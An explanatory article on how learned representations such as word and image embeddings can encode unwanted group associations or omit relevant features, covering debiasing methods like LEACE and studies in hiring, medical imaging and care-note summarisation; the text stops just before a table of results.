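# Encoded bias and missing features in learned representations

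## What a learned representation is and how it can mislead an evaluation

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from a text, an image or a record, and other software uses in place of the original. Systems that score job applicants, rank candidates for university admission or estimate a patient's risk of disease often use one model to turn the person's file into numbers and a second model to turn those numbers into a score. The numbers may include information that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's gender, and may omit information that should. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued in *Representation Learning* that the success of a learning algorithm generally depends on its representation, and proposed that this is because representations differ in how much they "entangle and hide" the factors behind the data.

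X is the original material, r is the function that the first model computes, and R = r(X) is the representation. R is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector, or point in space, so the distance between two representations can be measured. When a neural network learns r so that similar items lie close together, R is called an embedding. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way.

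### From a file to a vector

*On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure for representing text. A language model produces a vector for each word, adjusted to the words around it. A pooling step merges these into a single vector of fixed length, so a two-line note and a ten-page essay have the same number of entries. Developers then refine the model by contrastive training, adjusting it until the vectors of related texts, such as a question and its answer, lie closer together than those of unrelated texts. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single entry. The features that the vector expresses strongly depend on which pairs of texts the developers counted as related.

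Images go through a similar process. *CanViT* (2026) describes how DINOv3, a vision network, divides a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces, at its last layer, a vector that summarizes the whole picture.

A medical record has to be turned into a sequence before a model can process it. In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026), each patient's history starts with a control marker and the patient's sex, followed by clinical codes in chronological order, each with the patient's age in days. *PedsFM* (2026), a model of children's medical records, condenses a patient's sequence into one vector, either by averaging the model's internal vectors over all positions or by keeping only the last one. The Japanese model includes sex by design, but gender also enters the representation of an application essay through names, pronouns and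 turns of phrase, whether or not anyone intends it to.

### From a vector to a score

The second model is usually much simpler than the first. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked with 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They ran the résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts through an OpenAI embedding model, kept the first 250 numbers for each kind of document, and added some structured data, which gave about 1,000 numbers per applicant. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights:

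score = α₀ + α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + αₚRₚ

The fitting procedure chooses the weights α that best reproduce the labels. A label is the outcome or judgement that a model learns to predict, and here the labels came from the 4 to 20 points that admissions officers had given each application. A label can differ from the quality it stands for, because an admissions score is an opinion about an applicant and officers can be wrong about some groups more than others. Below, Y denotes the true quality and Y′ denotes the label.

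Often the first model stays fixed while the second one learns. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) kept a very large vision network fixed in one set of experiments. The network produced 4,096 numbers per X-ray, and only a small classifier with about 2.1 million adjustable parameters learned from the labels. Such a classifier can combine and reweight the numbers it receives, but it cannot extract anything more from the image.

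A learned vector can turn out to be only slightly better than a short list of well-chosen features. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) compared a learned embedding of hospital histories with a conventional index of a patient's other illnesses, each combined with age and sex. The comparison used AUC, a common measure of how often a score ranks a random positive case (a patient who develops the disease) above a random negative case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The embedding did better on 93 of 131 groups of diseases, but the median gain was 0.006, or about six more correctly ordered pairs in every thousand.

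The same method can test what information a representation contains. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some attribute, instead of the label, from R. Isley and colleagues' probe for self-reported gender reached an AUC of 0.996, although they had left explicit demographic fields out of the data.

That result shows that gender is available to the second model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap as a main limitation of probing. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, measured how wide the gap can be in eleven text encoders. Probes could tell positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy, yet the average cosine similarity was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher between sentences of the same sentiment than between sentences of opposite sentiment. Sentiment would therefore barely affect the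 results of a search tool that ranks texts by similarity, but a regression trained on the same vectors could easily use it.

### When two people look alike

Any second model gives the same score to two people with the same R, however long it trains, because R is its only input. A model that minimises squared error gives everyone who shares a representation the group's average label, E[Y′ | R]. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) start from this averaging in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. In one of their examples, a college stops using admissions essays, and disadvantaged students who write excellent ones lose their only way of showing that they excel.

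An omitted feature can now have an exact definition. Let S be a relevant feature, meaning an attribute that ought to bear on the decision. R omits S if the true quality Y still depends on S once R is fixed, that is, if for some representation r and two values s and s′

E[Y | R = r, S = s] ≠ E[Y | R = r, S = s′].

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, describe two patients who have identical chest X-rays, only one of whom has a collapsed lung. A physician who can reliably tell such patients apart must have information that the X-ray lacks, perhaps from examining them.

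Language models rarely give two different texts exactly the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random starting values of the network, different texts produce different vectors at the last position. The theorem covers standard text-generating models, but not vectors that someone has since averaged, rounded or cut short. A feature more often goes missing because it was never in the file, or because it leaves a trace too faint for the second model to use.

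Numbers are one example of information that can leave only a faint trace in an embedding. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* that notes recording blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 have almost identical wording but very different implications. They tested 13 embedding models on financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. On average, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Image encoders also miss some differences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of pictures with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP, a widely used encoder, but below 0.6 in another network.

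The definition therefore needs a practical version. Alur and colleagues call a set of cases indistinguishable, relative to a class of models, when no model in the class makes predictions that vary with the outcome inside the set by more than a small tolerance. The cases can have different vectors, as long as no model that someone might realistically use can distinguish them in this sense. On an X-ray task, they found that physicians' judgement could improve on the algorithms for a subset of nearly 30% of patients.

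### A worked example

Suppose that a candidate's quality is Y = 10A + 10B, where A is a test result and B is 1 if the candidate has done public service and 0 otherwise. A man and a woman with the same A and B are therefore equally good. Half of the candidates are women. A does not depend on B or on gender, but 60% of women and 40% of men have B = 1. At first, the labels Y′ are fair, meaning that Y′ = Y.

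Suppose the representation contains A and gender but not B. The best prediction then replaces 10B with its group average, which is 6 for women and 4 for men, so women score 10A + 6 and men score 10A + 4. Each group's average score is right, but a woman scores 2 points more than a man with the same A and B. This difference arises without any prejudice in the labels, because gender has become a proxy for B, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one.

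Removing gender gives everyone a score of 10A + 5. Candidates with the same A now get the same score, but women's average quality is 10A + 6 at any given A, so the system underrates women by 1 point on average and overrates men by the same amount. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove more generally that dropping a feature makes group membership useful for prediction even when true quality doesn't depend on it. In their model, using group membership then hurts the group with less of the dropped feature, which here is men.

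This case also shows why the definition above includes the word "relevant". If the representation contains only A, Y still depends on gender once R is fixed, just as it depends on B. The inequality alone would count both as omitted features, so someone has to judge that public service ought to matter and gender ought not.

If we also record B, the prediction becomes 10A + 10B, which is exactly right for each candidate, and equal candidates no longer get different predictions. Adding gender changes nothing, because A and B already determine the score. Women still score 2 points higher on average, since more of them have done public service.

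Next, make the labels unfair by taking 3 points off every woman's label. The best prediction of the new label is

E[Y′ | R] = E[Y | R] − 3 × P(woman | R).

Isley and colleagues use this step to prove more generally that label bias carries over into the score to the extent that the representation reveals group membership.

| The representation holds | Score with fair labels | Score after the deduction |
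|---|---|---|
| A and gender | women 10A + 6, men 10A + 4 | women 10A + 3, men 10A + 4 |
| A | 10A + 5 | 10A + 3.5 |
| A and B | 10A + 10B | 10A + 9.4B − 1.2 |
| A, B and gender | 10A + 10B | women 10A + 10B − 3, men 10A + 10B |

If the representation includes gender, the whole deduction falls on women. If it includes only A, everyone loses 1.5 points and the ranking doesn't change. If it includes A and B, the deduction depends on B. Women make up 60% of the candidates with B = 1, so the model deducts 1.8 points from everyone in that group. They make up 40% of those with B = 0, so it deducts 1.2 points from everyone there. The difference lowers the learned weight on public service from 10 to 9.4, which means a legitimate feature picks up a little of the bias because it correlates with gender. Equal candidates still get equal scores, but women's average lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.88.

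The two faults can also hide each other. If the deduction were 2 points instead of 3, a representation of A and gender would give everyone a score of 10A + 4. A test that changed only the gender on an application would find no difference in score, even though the labels are unfair and B is missing.

Real representations are harder to sort into rows because they can have hundreds of features, and any that vary with gender can substitute for a missing one. Isley and colleagues give a general formula that describes this effect exactly. Deleting the gender field does not produce the "A only" row either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that the name on a résumé can reveal gender, as can a combination of features such as a browsing history. When Isley and colleagues neutralised names, pronouns and other gendered terms in the applications, a probe still predicted gender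 with an AUC of 0.813.

### Four views of what goes wrong

Researchers disagree about which of these mechanisms matters most. Some think representations contain social associations that should not affect the decision, and that developers should find and remove them. Others think the main problem is missing features, because a system that cannot record a relevant feature will rely on a proxy for it. A third group points to the data and labels, because any accurate model will learn whatever prejudice they contain. A fourth group thinks researchers should look at how a system's decisions treat people rather than at its vectors.

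The same evidence can fit more than one of these problems. Amazon once built a hiring tool that penalised résumés containing words like "women's". The common explanation is biased historical hiring data, but Isley and colleagues point out that a representation lacking job-relevant features correlated with gender could have produced a similar penalty. The two problems need different remedies. Removing group information should make evaluations fairer if the problem is unwanted associations, but in the example above it left women underrated. If features are missing, someone has to find them, and it is unclear whether an audit can detect a feature nobody has named, or how much a probe can establish about a named one. There is also disagreement over whether larger models and training on human feedback remove prejudice or only its visible signs, and over whether group membership is ever a relevant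 feature and who should decide that.

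## The view that representations contain associations they should not

Researchers who see unwanted associations as the main problem trace them to how models learn word vectors. A model gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Stereotypes affect how people use words, so a model that learns accurately from their writing will learn the stereotypes too, even if its developers hold none and every label is fair. When other developers build search engines and résumé screeners on the same vectors, the stereotypes carry over. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, concluded in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that AI trained on language "will inevitably imbibe these biases".

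### How word counts become distances

The classic evidence comes from an older type of embedding that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Language models that adjust a word's vector to its context have largely replaced it, but the mechanism is easier to see in the older type. GloVe, a well-known example, builds its vectors from counts of which words appear near each other. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used a version that GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. This version counts nearby words within a ten-word window and represents each of 2.2 million distinct words as 300 numbers.

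Two words get similar vectors if they tend to have the same neighbours, even if they rarely appear together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", since writers often leave out what they expect readers to assume. Counting how often the words appear together would therefore misleadingly link "nurse" with "male". In the embedding they studied, "nurse" is nevertheless closer to "female" than to "male", because the vectors reflect all the words that surround each word. An embedding can therefore contain a stereotype that few of the writers stated.

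Condensing the co-occurrence counts also strengthens the pattern. Caliskan and colleagues mention pilot experiments in which raw co-occurrence gave much weaker results. Training on images can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites research on image labelling in which trained models amplified the gender bias in their training data.

### The word embedding association test

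Psychologists measure unconscious associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts. Most people group flowers with pleasant words faster than they group insects with them. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT.

The test needs two equally large sets of target words, T₁ and T₂, such as names of flowers and names of insects, and two sets of attribute words, A₁ and A₂, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, it computes

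s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A₁ − average cos(w, a) over A₂,

which is positive if w is closer to the first set of attributes. The effect size is

d = (average s over T₁ − average s over T₂) / standard deviation of s over all target words.

To get a p-value, the researchers split the target words into two equal sets in every other possible way and count how often the difference is larger than the original one.

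Suppose "engineer" and "scientist" have s values of 0.10 and 0.06 on a male–female comparison, and "nurse" and "librarian" have −0.02 and −0.06. The averages differ by 0.12 and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.063, so d is 1.9. The maximum is 2, reached when all the words within each set have the same value. If every value were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.9. A large d can therefore come from tiny differences in cosine, because d measures how cleanly the two sets separate.

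Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychological studies, and every association they tested appeared in GloVe. These are six of the comparisons:

| Target words | Attribute words | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
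| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns of numbers are not on the same scale, because d comes from people's response times in the human studies but reflects variation between words in GloVe. The researchers also tested names from a well-known field experiment, in which employers offered more interviews to applicants with European American names than to those with African American names, even though their résumés were identical. In GloVe, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. That fits the idea that shared associations influence hiring, though it doesn't show that a system using GloVe would make the same decisions.

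Caliskan and colleagues also compared how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations leaned towards female words with the percentage of women who worked in each occupation in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. The same vectors therefore contain both prejudice and fairly accurate labour statistics, and their geometry does not distinguish the two. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan define prejudice as bias that people can identify only by its harmful consequences. They therefore argue that no algorithm can remove prejudice unless someone first decides which associations are harmful.

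Researchers still use the test, including on newer models. Wolfe and Caliskan applied it to three models that represent pictures and text together in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (2022). Using standardised photographs, they found that the models associated White people with words for a collective in-group more strongly than they did Asian, Black or Latino people. *ML-EAT* (2024) warns against relying on a single effect size. By the formula above, the effect size d can be large because engineers lean male and nurses lean female, or because both lean male but engineers lean more strongly.

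### Finding a gender direction and removing it

While Caliskan and colleagues measured associations, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove one from word2vec, another embedding with one vector per word, trained on Google News. Subtracting vectors in such an embedding can solve analogies. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

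To find such pairs systematically, they scored every pair of words x and y by cos(she − he, x − y), requiring x and y to be at most a distance of 1 apart so that the two words were related in meaning. Ten American crowd workers then judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. For 29 pairs, including "nurse–surgeon" and "sewing–carpentry", at least half of the workers judged the analogy to be a stereotype. For 72 pairs, including "queen–king", at least half considered it appropriate.

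A single pair such as "woman" and "man" gives only a rough idea of where gender lies in the space, partly because "man" has other meanings, as in "man the station". The researchers therefore took ten pairs, computed the difference within each, and used principal component analysis to find the direction that best accounted for all ten. One direction explained most of the variation. They called it g, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from a word's vector v:

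v′ = v − (v·g)g

The product v·g measures how far v extends in the gender direction. Multiplying it by g gives the part of v in that direction, and subtracting that part from v leaves a vector at right angles to g. They then rescaled this vector to length 1.

They did not want to do this to words such as "father" or "queen", which refer to gender by definition. They picked 218 such words by hand, using dictionary definitions, and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words in the full vocabulary. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" to differ only along g, which made "babysit" equally close to both.

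Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6% after it. The original embedding gave "nurse" as the female counterpart of "doctor", while the new one gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

Associations between two words that are both supposed to be gender-neutral were harder to correct with this method. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by the researchers' measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the projection, baseball terms such as "infielder" replaced "receptionist" near the softball end. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this improvement qualitative because they had no independent way to know how much of such a similarity should remain.

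### Learning representations that hide group membership

Three years earlier, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, had proposed building the protection into the representation from the start. Their system describes each person by K probabilities, one for each of K "prototypes", which are typical points among the data. The closer a person's record is to a prototype, the higher the probability. Training chooses the prototypes to minimise a sum of three errors with adjustable weights:

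L = a·L_group + b·L_detail + c·L_label

L_group compares the protected group's average probability for each prototype with everyone else's and adds up the differences. L_detail measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original records, and L_label measures how badly they predict the outcome. The system is therefore trained to discard group membership and keep the other information.

If L_group reaches zero, the two groups have the same average representation. A later model that computes a weighted sum of the K probabilities must then give both groups the same average score, whatever weights it uses. This holds even if the later model's developers do not cooperate and do not know which group anyone belongs to.

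This approach, however, requires training the representation with this goal in mind. Large embedding models are expensive to train, and their users often receive only the finished vectors. Later researchers therefore looked for ways to remove an attribute after training, which they call concept erasure.

### From repeated projection to LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, repeats Bolukbasi and colleagues' subtraction many times. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The process stops when a new classifier is no more accurate than always guessing the largest group, or when the user decides to stop.

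Every round of INLP removes useful information along with the attribute. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the vectors of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than guessing. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions in one step. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) had earlier proposed another alternative to INLP, which treats erasure as a game between a projection trained to hide the attribute and a linear classifier trained to detect it. When Belrose and colleagues tested this method on gender, it came close to complete linear erasure, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

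For a representation R with average μ, LEACE computes

R′ = R − W⁺PW(R − μ).

The factors apply from right to left:

- R − μ is the person's difference from the average vector.
- W "whitens" this difference. It rescales and mixes the numbers so that they all have the same variance and none correlates with another. If Σ is the covariance matrix of R, then W is the pseudoinverse of its square root (a pseudoinverse is the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one).
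- P keeps only the part that varies with the attribute. It projects onto the directions in the whitened space that have a non-zero covariance with group membership. With two groups there is at most one such direction.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening and puts the result back into the original units.

Subtracting that result from R removes everything about the attribute that a linear model could use.

A small example shows the benefit of whitening. Suppose each representation has two numbers. The second is a legitimate trait N, with average 0 and variance 1. The first is N + 1 for women and N − 1 for men. There are equally many women and men, and N doesn't depend on gender. The groups' averages differ only in the first number, so a plain projection sets that number to zero and leaves (0, N). LEACE accounts for the correlation between the two numbers. The first minus the second is the gender signal,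 so LEACE subtracts only that and leaves (N, N). Both versions hide gender, but LEACE changes the vectors half as much in mean squared distance. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other method of this type can hide the attribute from linear models with a smaller change.

They also tried LEACE on short biographies, using BERT's vectors to predict each person's profession. Before erasure, the classifier's chance of recognising, say, a surgeon as a surgeon differed between women and men by 0.198, on a kind of average over professions. Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors.

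Because LEACE changes little else in a representation, researchers can also apply it to every layer of a network in turn. Belrose and colleagues did this to erase part-of-speech information from several language models. In the smallest LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. At least for grammar, language models depend heavily on information that linear methods can find and remove.

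### What linear guardedness guarantees

LEACE achieves a property called linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, such as squared error or the usual loss for classifiers. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex error, a linear predictor's average error on a group is never lower than its error at the group's average vector. If all the groups share that vector, always guessing the predictor's output there does at least as well as using the predictor on each example.

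This makes the guarantee easy to check, and it covers every possible linear predictor. But the condition only constrains averages, so a nonlinear model may still recover the attribute. Suppose a representation is a single number that is 0 for every man and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for each woman. Both groups have an average of 0, so the number linearly guards gender, but a model that squares it can identify every woman. Belrose and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to block all nonlinear models without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

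Equal averages also do not ensure equal selection. In the same example, an employer who accepts everyone above 0.5 takes half of the women and none of the men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about rankings, that a linear score can have the same average in two groups and still carry information about a person's group. It adds that LEACE estimates its averages from a sample, so the guarantee holds for that sample but not automatically for new people. A linear probe's failure on the data used for the erasure is therefore not evidence that the erasure protects people outside that data.

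He et al. are mainly concerned with information that remains detectable among people with the same outcome. They used LEACE on chest X-ray vectors to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, but a model could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the average vectors of patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis instead of over all patients.

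### Erasing attributes without labels for them

INLP, LEACE and Zemel and colleagues' method all require labels for which group each person belongs to, at least for the training data. Many organisations do not collect that information, and privacy law may forbid it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what people write about themselves.

The data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where many users post a short profile. The task was to predict whether readers would find an answer helpful. A language model turned the question and answer into one vector and the author's profile into another. The method, H-SAL, calculates how each number in the first vector varies with each number in the second, and finds the directions in the question-and-answer vectors that vary most with the profiles. It then removes the 50 strongest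 directions with the same subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender. A profile may mention a job, a home town and a native language, so H-SAL can weaken the encoding of several attributes at once.

On Stack Overflow, the classifier's accuracy before any removal differed between authors' countries by 11.5 points on the researchers' measure. Removing 50 random directions reduced the gap to 10.8. SAL, which uses country labels, reduced it to 3.4, and H-SAL, which does not, reduced it to 2.0. Accuracy on the main task fell from 67.4% to 66.8% with SAL and to 65.1% with H-SAL. The comparison slightly favours H-SAL because SAL removed fewer directions.

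Results for other attributes were less consistent. On the English-language site, H-SAL reduced the gap between more and less active users from 9.6 to 6.5, while SAL reduced it to 3.6. On Stack Overflow, where there was almost no gender gap, H-SAL raised it from 0.3 to 1.5. The gender labels came from matching display names to British baby-name records, so those figures are rough.

H-SAL depends on profiles revealing the attribute in a way that overlaps with how the answers reveal it. Shao and colleagues give a counterexample in which answers vary with both the profile and the attribute, but the profile and the attribute are unrelated. Removing the profile directions would then not help. An organisation with no group labels could not tell whether it was in that situation, because measuring the gap requires labels.

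### Why repair the representation once

The argument for working on representations is partly practical, since one embedding may serve thousands of applications and its developers cannot inspect them all. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) starts from the case where third parties with unknown aims will use the vectors. Zemel and colleagues suggest that an impartial body, possibly a regulator, produce the representation, and that vendors build whatever they like from it without seeing the original records. Methods that make a single classifier fair cannot be used here because they require knowing what the classifier will be used to decide.

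There is also a mathematical argument for erasure. Completely erasing group information from the vectors would prevent any current or future model built on them from treating the groups differently, because the vectors are the model's only input. Linear erasure provides a weaker version of this protection.

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe how an uncorrected word embedding might do harm in a product unrelated to gender. In their hypothetical example, a search engine looks for computer science students at a university, and two of them, John and Mary, have web pages that are identical except for their names. The embedding helps the engine match "graduate research assistant" with "PhD student", but it also places computing terms closer to "John" than to "Mary". The engine therefore ranks John's page higher, and employers find Mary less often. The example explains why they wanted to change the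 vectors before anyone built the search engine. They accepted that the link between programmers and men might sometimes be a useful statistic, but still recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

Caliskan and colleagues were more doubtful about erasure, although their test supplied much of the evidence for the problem. In the 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that developers cannot entirely eliminate prejudice from a system that learns from human culture, and that they must compensate for it. In the published paper, they recommended stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable, for example through mathematical rules against discrimination in decisions, and leaving the learned associations in a separate part of the system.

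## The view that representations lack features that matter

Concept erasure can remove information from a representation but cannot add any. The argument that missing features are a more serious fault than encoded bias starts from this limit. A developer can remove a direction from vectors that encode too much, but neither a better downstream model nor more training data will restore a relevant feature that the vectors lack.

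A missing feature can also produce what looks like prejudice, because group membership can become a proxy for that feature even when the labels are fair. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### How much weight group membership picks up

Let A stand for the relevant features that the representation records and B for one that it omits. True quality is

Y = βA + γB,

so one unit of B is worth γ points. Suppose that among people with the same A, women have on average δ more of B than men. A model that knows A and gender can do no better than replace B with its group average:

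E[Y | A, gender] = βA + γE[B | A, gender].

For a woman and a man with the same A, the term βA cancels, and the difference between their scores is

γE[B | A, woman] − γE[B | A, man] = γδ.

Gender therefore gets a weight of γδ, although it has no effect on true quality. In the opening example, public service was worth 10 points, and 60% of women and 40% of men had done it, so the gap between equal candidates was 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If several features are missing, their contributions add up, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

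Both factors have to be non-zero. If men and women had done public service equally often, leaving it out would make the scores less accurate but would not favour either group.

Adding a rough sign of public service to the representation removes only part of the gender bias. Suppose the sign is right 80% of the time, both for candidates who have done public service and for those who haven't. Among candidates with a positive sign, about 86% of the women and 73% of the men have done public service. The difference is 13 percentage points, and it is the same among candidates with a negative sign. Gender's weight therefore falls from 2 points to 1.3, a reduction of about a third.

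Deleting gender redistributes the error. If women make up a share q of the people with the same A, the new score is too low for women by (1 − q)γδ on average and too high for men by qγδ. With equal numbers of women and men, both errors are 1 point. If only 10% of the candidates were women, the score would be 1.8 points too low for women on average and 0.2 points too high for men. A small group with more of the missing feature therefore has a much larger average error than the other group.

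In a text embedding, gender has no entry of its own, but Isley and colleagues derive a formula that covers this case. It describes a correspondence experiment, a test that changes only the signs of group membership in an application and compares the resulting evaluations. Let s be the average difference between the vectors of the male and female versions. For a linear score with weights α, the average difference in score is

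bias = s·α = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ.

If R omits B, each weight αₖ includes an extra γλₖ, where λₖ is the weight that entry k would get in the best linear formula for predicting B from R. Changing the name and pronouns shifts the formula's prediction by s·λ, which moves the score by γ times that shift. The missing feature therefore adds γ(s·λ) to the bias.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

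A study of knee pain provides some of the best evidence for this view. The faulty representation in it was the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which doctors designed and use to rate the severity of osteoarthritis on an X-ray as a whole number from 0 to 4. According to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), the grade was developed in the 1950s using a population that was not very diverse. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee might make their pain worse, or their knees might have damage that the grade does not record. The explanation affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy only address causes within the knee.

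A team that included the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one examination. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients' scores averaged 10.6 points lower than those of the other patients, 97% of whom were white.

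The researchers trained a neural network to predict the reported pain from the X-ray alone. During training, it also had to predict the standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, which steered it towards medically meaningful patterns. It received none of these as input. The researchers then tested it on 1,295 patients whose images were not used in training.

To find out how much of the racial gap a measure of severity explained, they predicted pain from both race and that measure and looked at the weight that remained on race. This weight corresponds to γδ in the formula, and unrecorded knee damage is one possible missing feature.

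| Measure of severity | Racial gap that remains | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Standard grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two shares, 3–16% and 33–56%, do not overlap. The network also explained more of the pain gaps by income (32% versus 16%) and by education (30% versus 8%).

Leskovec told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee", but the figures support this for only part of the gap. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and may come from outside the knee or from damage that an X-ray does not show. The network's predictions also accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

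One objection is that the network might have learned to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them, since neural networks can detect a patient's race from medical images. Its prediction would then reduce the weight on race without adding any information about patients' knees.

The researchers checked whether the network's prediction merely stood in for race. If it did, the prediction should lose its weight once the regression includes race, but adding race, income and education lowered the weight only from 0.94 to 0.83. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone, among non-Black patients alone, and within each income and education group.

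These checks show that the network found something besides race, but race could still have contributed to the 43%. In an experiment designed to study the diversity of training data, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn directly that Black patients report more pain. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers attribute the difference to the diversity of the data, but some of it could come from recognising race.

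Other shortcuts are possible. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a US health system, later trained networks of the same basic design to predict things from knee X-rays that a knee cannot show. The X-rays came from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Dartmouth Health. Medical Independent (2025) reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for whether patients avoid refried beans and 0.73 for whether they avoid beer. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

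The pain researchers had guarded against some of this. Their network's prediction kept most of its weight (0.77) when they adjusted for recruitment site, time of examination, body mass index, drinking and several other factors. They also trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site, so a shortcut that depended on one clinic's equipment would not have worked. The network still explained 31% of the racial gap on average, against 7% for the grade.

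The researchers also simulated how the omission might affect patients' eligibility for surgery. In the simulation, a knee qualified if the patient had severe pain and the knee was classed as severe. The standard grade and the network's score classed the same number of knees as severe. Under the standard grade, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified, compared with 22% under the network's score. The researchers did not observe surgeons' actual decisions. The grade evidently omits something relevant, but the study does not identify it, because the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network had used.

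This result depended on using patients' own reports as the training label. When the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the standard grade instead, it reproduced the grade closely, so it would have missed much of what the grade misses.

### Summaries that leave out more about women

The formula assumes that the representation omits B for everyone, but a system can also omit more about one group than another. Some care services in the United States and Britain use language models to summarize long case notes. These summaries work like representations, because a care manager who reads only the summary cannot consider what it leaves out.

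*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether summaries of care notes omit women's needs more often than men's. Rickman took notes on 617 older people from a London local authority and used Meta's Llama 3 to write a gender-swapped version of each. Pairs were discarded if any of their matching sentences differed in word count, not counting gendered words. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two older models, BART and T5, then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Both versions of a note described the same needs, so any consistent difference must have come from the summarising model.

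Rickman counted how often the summaries used terms related to health:

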